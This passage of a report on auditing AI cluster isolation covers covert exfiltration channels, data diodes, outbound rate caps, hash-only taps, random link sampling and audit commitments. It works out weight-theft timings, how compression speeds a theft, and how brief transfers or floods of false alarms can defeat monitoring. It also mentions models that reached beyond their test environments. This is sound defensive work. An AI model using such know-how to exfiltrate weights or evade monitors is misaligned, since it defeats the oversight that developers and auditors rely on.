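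Most covert channels are therefore far too slow for model weights, and the fastest would need weeks of undisturbed access to the right machine. Small secrets would take much less time. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup drive, needs only the key, which even the heat channel could send in a day and a half. TEMPEST-LoRa could send ten megabytes of source code in about an hour at its top rate. It also works with ordinary commercial receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system, so the attacker may not have to install special equipment near the building.

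ESET found no confirmed use of covert physical signals in any publicly disclosed attack up to 2021, and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a radio signal leaves no infected drive for investigators to find. The fastest channel in the comparison, 27 times as fast as the next, also appeared after ESET's review. But the advice still holds for model weights, because a drive can carry in minutes what the best covert channel would take days to send.

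Removing one component may not stop these signals. In *PIXHELL Attack*, Guri (2024) sent data by sound across two meters from computers without loudspeakers, by displaying patterns that made the screen's electronic parts hum. Distance and shielding are more general defenses. TrojPix's signal was strongest at about 148 and 297 megahertz, well within the range that the SL5 draft's shielded racks must block. A workstation outside those racks would depend on the room's shielding.

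Auditors can test the shielding directly. They run a harmless program that makes a workstation's video cable emit a known pattern, then look for the pattern with a receiver outside the protected area. If they can't detect it, they should repeat the test with the receiver inside to confirm that the program was transmitting.

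## Designing clusters whose isolation can be checked

A cluster's design determines how much work an audit takes. If dozens of firewalls, proxies and support lines cross the boundary, auditors have to understand every one. An operator who plans for the audit can keep these crossings few and simple, and rarely change them.

Suppose a cluster has 12 approved crossings, each behind a firewall with 200 rules. Auditors have to understand 2,400 rules, and a mistake in any of them could open a route. If the operator can replace these crossings with two devices whose hardware carries data in only one direction, the auditors have two devices to take apart instead. They still have to confirm that nothing else crosses the boundary. That is easier if every approved cable leaves through one panel in one wall, because any cable that leaves elsewhere is then unapproved.

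Fixed crossings also slow drift. In the earlier example, 200 changes a day gave a 59 percent chance of a new route within 90 days. If only two of those daily changes could affect the boundary, the chance would fall to 0.9 percent. A technician could still plug a modem into a server, so the searches for radios and unlisted cables have to continue.

### One-way links

In an ordinary fiber link, each end has a laser for sending and a light sensor for receiving. In an optical data diode, the sending end has only a laser, the receiving end has only a sensor, and a single fiber joins them. An intruder who takes over the computer at the receiving end can't send anything back through the fiber, because that end has no laser.

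*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a working draft about monitoring data centers under agreements between rival states, suggests two more precautions. The first is to leave the laser out of the diode's receiving end, even if the diode contains an optical isolator, a part that lets light of a given wavelength through in only one direction. The second is to put splitters, which copy the light without electronics, on both sides of the diode so that the operator can watch for a signal going the wrong way.

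Auditors should also look for ways around the diode. The computers at its two ends may both have management controllers, and if those controllers share a management network, data can return that way.

Some products and designs are called "unidirectional" even though only software blocks their outbound traffic. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, compare receivers that have no transmitting circuit, certified hardware diodes, and ordinary internet connections on which software has turned off outbound traffic. The software version works only as long as the software is correct and nobody changes its settings, so an auditor should treat it as a firewall.

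#### Working without acknowledgments

Most network software stops working when the return path disappears. TCP can't even open a connection. Operators therefore put a proxy computer at each end of the diode. A file crosses in four steps:

1. The sending proxy accepts the file over an ordinary connection and acknowledges it.
2. It cuts the file into numbered packets, adds repair packets and a checksum, and sends everything at a fixed rate. The rate has to be one the receiver can always handle, because the receiver can't ask the sender to slow down.
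3. The receiving proxy puts the packets in order, uses the repair packets to fill any gaps, and verifies the checksum.
4. It passes the complete file on over a new connection, or discards it and alerts the staff on its own side.

The repair packets are needed because even rare losses add up. A one-terabyte file sent in 1,000-byte packets takes a billion packets, so if one in a million is lost, about 1,000 will be missing. If the sender adds 5 repair packets to every 100 data packets, using a code that can rebuild the group from any 100 of the 105, a group fails only if it loses six or more packets. Losses tend to come in bursts, so the sender should also mix packets from many groups instead of sending one group at a time.

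The sender never learns whether the file arrived. If it didn't, someone at the receiving end has to ask for it again another way, such as by telephone, or wait for a scheduled repeat.

Services that answer requests need a bigger change. A server behind an inward diode can't request a software package from a public registry, so staff outside have to choose the packages in advance and send the whole collection. Outside name lookups and online license checks won't work at all.

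| Direction of the diode | What it can carry | What it blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward only | Training data and software updates | Weights and other data leaving through it | Harmful files can enter |
| Outward only | Logs, alerts and results | Commands coming in through it | Weights can leave |
| One each way | Requests to a model and its answers | Little, if a program inside can use both | The pair forms a two-way route |

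If an operator installs one diode in each direction, auditors can examine each direction separately and the operator can set a different limit on each. But the pair doesn't isolate the cluster, and it doesn't give twice the protection of a single diode.

#### Harmful content in the permitted direction

A diode that lets updates in will also let malware in. Srinivasan and Vasu list several kinds of incoming data that could cause harm, including files that exploit a flaw in the program that reads them, compressed files that expand until they fill the memory, and firmware updates that alter a model's weights. They recommend that the receiver verify a digital signature before it processes anything else.

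The signature moves the problem to whoever holds the signing key. Srinivasan and Vasu offer a proof that a remote attacker has no channel into their system, which is a single AI terminal rather than a cluster. The proof depends partly on their definitions, because they class an attacker who takes over the transmitter as a supply chain threat. An auditor should count that attacker as an outsider with a route in. (The paper also discloses a patent application on the design.)

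Signatures help even less with training data. An operator's signature on a billion web pages shows only that nobody has changed them since they were signed. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for poisoned data but admit that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An inward diode does at least stop malware from sending data back through it, so the attacker has to plan the sabotage in advance and can't see whether it worked.

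### Limiting how fast data can leave

A useful cluster has to let some results out. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware cap on how fast data can leave each Weight Enclave, a small network that holds the most valuable models. The cap works without identifying stolen data, and even if nobody notices the theft. It relies on weights being much larger than the outputs people need.

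Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

One way to cap the rate of outbound data is to send it all over a link whose chips can't run faster than the cap. A speed limit in a switch's settings is much weaker, since anyone with the administrator's password can raise it. Auditors can test a cap of 1 megabit a second by sending a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers, which should take at least 22 hours. They should test every crossing at the same time, because a thief could use them all at once.

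The SL5 draft leaves the actual limit open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers. The choice is difficult because the time depends so much on what the thief wants:

| What leaves | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| The same weights, compressed to 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
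| A small model of 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| Source code of 10 megabytes | under 1 second | under 1 second | 80 seconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | under 1 second | under 1 second | under 1 second |

A thief could realistically compress the weights. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a thief could round each one to 4 bits and accept a somewhat worse model. Having several crossings would speed up the theft further. Ten crossings, each capped at 1 megabit a second, would let the compressed weights out in less than five days.

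The draft assumes an attacker who works for years, so 185 days isn't very long. To keep an attacker from taking 2 terabytes of weights within five years, the operator would have to cap total outgoing traffic at about 100 kilobits a second, or 25 if the attacker can compress the weights to a quarter of their size. But an attacker who has to hide among legitimate traffic can't use the whole cap. With a tenth of a 1-megabit-a-second cap, taking 2 terabytes would take about five years, and by then the model would probably be worth much less. The draft also asks operators to count the data that leaves and to look for steganography, which is data hidden inside ordinary-looking content.

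The cap suits clusters used internally much better than clusters that serve outside customers. If a token of text takes four bytes, 1 megabit a second is enough for about 31,000 tokens a second, which would serve a large research staff. If the illustrative cluster's 8,000 accelerators produced a million tokens a second for outside customers, the cap would have to be at least 32 megabits a second, and 2 terabytes could leave in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues say that operators need other controls if the weights aren't much larger than the outputs. They mainly have in mind a company whose models do AI research internally.

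They also suggest ways to send less data out of the enclave. A program inside the enclave can remove the model's reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into one. A model can also write a plan for an experiment that less capable models outside the enclave then carry out. None of this protects small secrets, and an outsider who collects enough of a model's answers may be able to train an imitation without taking the weights.

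Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives. One drive can carry as much data as the cap would allow through in 185 days, so the register of drives becomes as important as the cap.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design that applies these ideas to a whole building. It describes SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a finished model. Because the facilities don't train models, they can do without most of the connections, software changes and staff that training requires.

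The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions and uses data diodes to control the direction in which data moves. Partitions exchange messages under formally verified protocols. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 1,000-byte message has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The proof is practical only for small components, which is one reason RAND wants each component to be purpose-built with as few features as possible. The proof also covers only the properties included in the specification. If the engineers forget to specify that a component must never send its memory contents to the next partition, the component can leak them even after it has been proven correct.

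Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026) describe what appears to be the same project in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with a general data center, listed each step of its operation, and repeatedly removed steps and features it could do without. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. It allows for delays and intermittent operation. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

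RAND says that operators can build such a facility now with proven technologies, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, which suggests that nobody has built one yet. It considers the design unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A facility that runs intermittently seems poorly suited to emergency response, unless the final design dropped that feature or the work is planning rather than live dispatch.

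### What a closed design costs

Because a closed cluster's software changes only with approved deliveries, a known flaw may stay in place for months. An ordinary cluster can install a security fix within a day. Defenders of the closed design can reply that a flaw matters only if an attacker can send something that reaches it. A component that accepts only short messages in one format exposes much less code than a web server does. This argument is good for RAND's facility but weaker for a training cluster, which runs new code every day that its operator can't prove entirely correct.

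The SL5 draft divides work within the air gap between a Weight Enclave and the area outside it. Only tested and signed programs run in the enclave, so engineers can't write and run code interactively there. Researchers and models can try out new code quickly in confined environments outside the enclave. The enclave's restrictions would most affect researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights and often change their programs many times a day.

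Training one model across several sites is harder because the sites have to exchange updates that may be about as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit a second, one exchange of 2 terabytes would take 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may be infeasible under their rules. As a speculative alternative, they suggest a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which the sites exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them. Sites that would otherwise exchange updates every minute would then make 1 exchange a day instead of 1,440, and nobody has shown that a frontier model would train well that way.

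Operators who train a model across several sites have to choose between a fast link that auditors can't easily check and a slower training method. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* doesn't treat this as an immediate dealbreaker, because its author expects the largest clusters to become big enough to train a model at one site.

An operator may also refuse to pay for all this before a threat appears. The SL5 Task Force proposes starting early on the parts that take longest to build, such as the walls and the hardware, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Limiting the number of cable openings and marking them clearly costs little in a new building but would be very expensive to do in a finished one.

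### Convincing an outsider

So far, the auditors have worked for the operator or at least had its full cooperation. A customer, regulator or foreign government may want to know that a cluster is isolated without taking the operator's word for it. But the operator has reason to limit what they see, because a complete list of cables and firewall rules would be very useful to a thief.

| Evidence the auditor needs | Why the operator hesitates | Possible compromise |
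|---|---|---|
| Inventory and cable map | It shows an attacker where to start | The auditor reads it on site and takes no copy |
| Router and firewall settings | They reveal weaknesses and customers | Both sides watch the reachability analysis run, and only the result leaves |
| Boundary devices | Inspection may damage them or reveal a supplier's secrets | The auditor picks one at random and a laboratory takes it apart |
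| Traffic across the boundary | It contains code, customer data or weights | The auditor receives short codes and checks random samples on site |
| Security alerts and repair tickets | They may be embarrassing or create legal risks | The auditor reads them under a confidentiality agreement |

The SL5 draft lets the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the protected areas, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

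Most research on checks by outsiders, such as *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concerns treaties between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

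This research is about determining what a data center computes, rather than whether it is isolated. Auditors checking isolation can ignore most of the traffic between chips and concentrate on the boundary. But they have less room for error, because a single hidden cable is enough to defeat isolation, whereas a treaty inspector may be able to tolerate a small amount of hidden computing.

#### Taps that reveal only hashes

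*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* sets out one way to let outsiders check traffic they aren't allowed to read:

1. A passive splitter copies the light from a fiber to the outsider's tap. The splitter has no electronics, so nobody can reprogram it.
2. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if any bit of the traffic changes, and sends only the hash to the outsider.
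3. The operator keeps the traffic.
4. Later, the outsider picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching traffic in a sealed computing environment on site.
5. Programs in that environment check the traffic against what the operator declared and release only a short answer in an agreed format.

The tap is a new crossing, and the operator has no reason to trust it. The operator can use another splitter to see everything the tap sends and recompute each hash. The operator also converts the tap's signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. Sending the signal on in batches or at random times removes any message hidden in the timing. The outsider uses one more splitter to confirm that the operator hasn't changed the hashes.

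The tap's output rate can also have a very low cap. If the tap sends one 256-bit hash for every gigabyte that crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link, its output is 320 bits a second. Even a tap that sent stolen data in place of every hash would need about 1,600 years to leak 2 terabytes.

#### Sampling links at random

Recording every fast link would be expensive, so the draft proposes tapping all of them and recording a few at random. The operator can't predict which link the outsider will record, or when.

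Suppose 100 fibers join two sites, and the outsider has five recorders and moves them to new random fibers every hour. A secret transfer on one fiber has a 5 percent chance of being recorded if it lasts one hour and a 95 percent chance if it lasts 60 hours. At 10 gigabits a second, sending the 2 terabytes takes 27 minutes, so the theft would usually go unrecorded. A cap on the transfer rate makes sampling far more effective, since a theft that takes 185 days will almost certainly be recorded at some point. Someone still has to recognize the theft in the recording, which is hard if both the stolen data and the declared traffic are encrypted.

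The draft argues that a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a state from secretly breaking a treaty. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss from getting caught is larger than the gain. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain.

That argument is plausible for a government that could lose a treaty, but much weaker for a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights once and doesn't mind if the victim finds out the next day. A commenter on the draft raised a similar doubt about misaligned AI models, which might not be deterred by the consequences of discovery. Other readers pointed out that the checking software would raise many false alarms, and a cheater could hide among them until the inspectors learned to ignore such alarms. The author agrees that the two sides need to test for common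 false alarms and settle in advance how to investigate each one.

#### Seals and attestation

Outsiders also need to know that a boundary device is still the one they approved. In attestation, the device measures its software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. An auditor anywhere can then compare the signed result with the approved version. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to do this too. They warn that current commercial products have gaps, for example that their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for.

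Attestation shows which software a device started with, but not whether someone has run a second cable around the device. It is also only as trustworthy as the chip. Researchers have made malicious chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore relies on splitters, diodes and enclosures that both sides can inspect, and each side trusts only its own processors.

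Tamper-evident seals can show that someone has opened an enclosure, but the author doubts they will stop a highly capable state any time soon. The draft assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously.

#### Links that nobody declared

Taps can't detect traffic on a cable that nobody has told the outsider about. The tap design assumes that monitored servers can communicate with the outside only through tapped links, which is what an isolation audit is meant to check. The taps can therefore be used to check the declared crossings, but not to establish that there are no others.

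Baker and colleagues make the same division for computing, separating the task of checking declared uses from that of ruling out undeclared ones, and they rely partly on people for the second. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If five technicians know about a secret cable and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. The technicians could not report a modem that an outside spy hid in a server before delivery, because they would not know about it.

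The remaining option is to search the walls and racks and scan for radio signals, with the outsider choosing where and when. A compact cluster in one sealed room is much easier to search than one spread across a shared building.

Operators can already buy some of the parts, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use. But Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested. They expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The complete tap system is a proposal in its second draft, and its author has asked readers to find mistakes.

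### What current standards require

None of the main standards sets a pass-or-fail test for whether a whole AI cluster is isolated. The closest is the exfiltration test in NIST's control catalog. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes that control but sets no interval, so each operator would decide how often to test. An operator could also pass by testing only the crossings it already knows about.

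NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, identifies threats and suggests solutions. It is a guideline, so even the final version would not by itself oblige a private company to test anything. FAI's findings imply that ISO 27001 or SOC 2 certification doesn't ensure such testing either. RAND's August report is a strategy for building a new kind of facility and doesn't apply to existing clusters.

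The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

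In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

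The published accounts of the accord mention no test of network isolation. The closest commitment is that the companies are to ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this commitment to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. Testing outbound connections would be an obvious way to check whether a company is keeping it, but would show little about whether an outsider can get in.

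In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that firms that do the work properly don't lose business to firms that don't. Auditors would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable. A thorough isolation audit takes weeks and may require shutting down equipment, while a review of company policies takes a few days, and under the accord as reported, either might count. The minimum standards due in January could rule out the shorter review by requiring auditors to send test traffic from every server and inspect every crossing in person. Without such a rule, a company could meet every deadline in the accord before anyone had tried to open a connection from inside its clusters.
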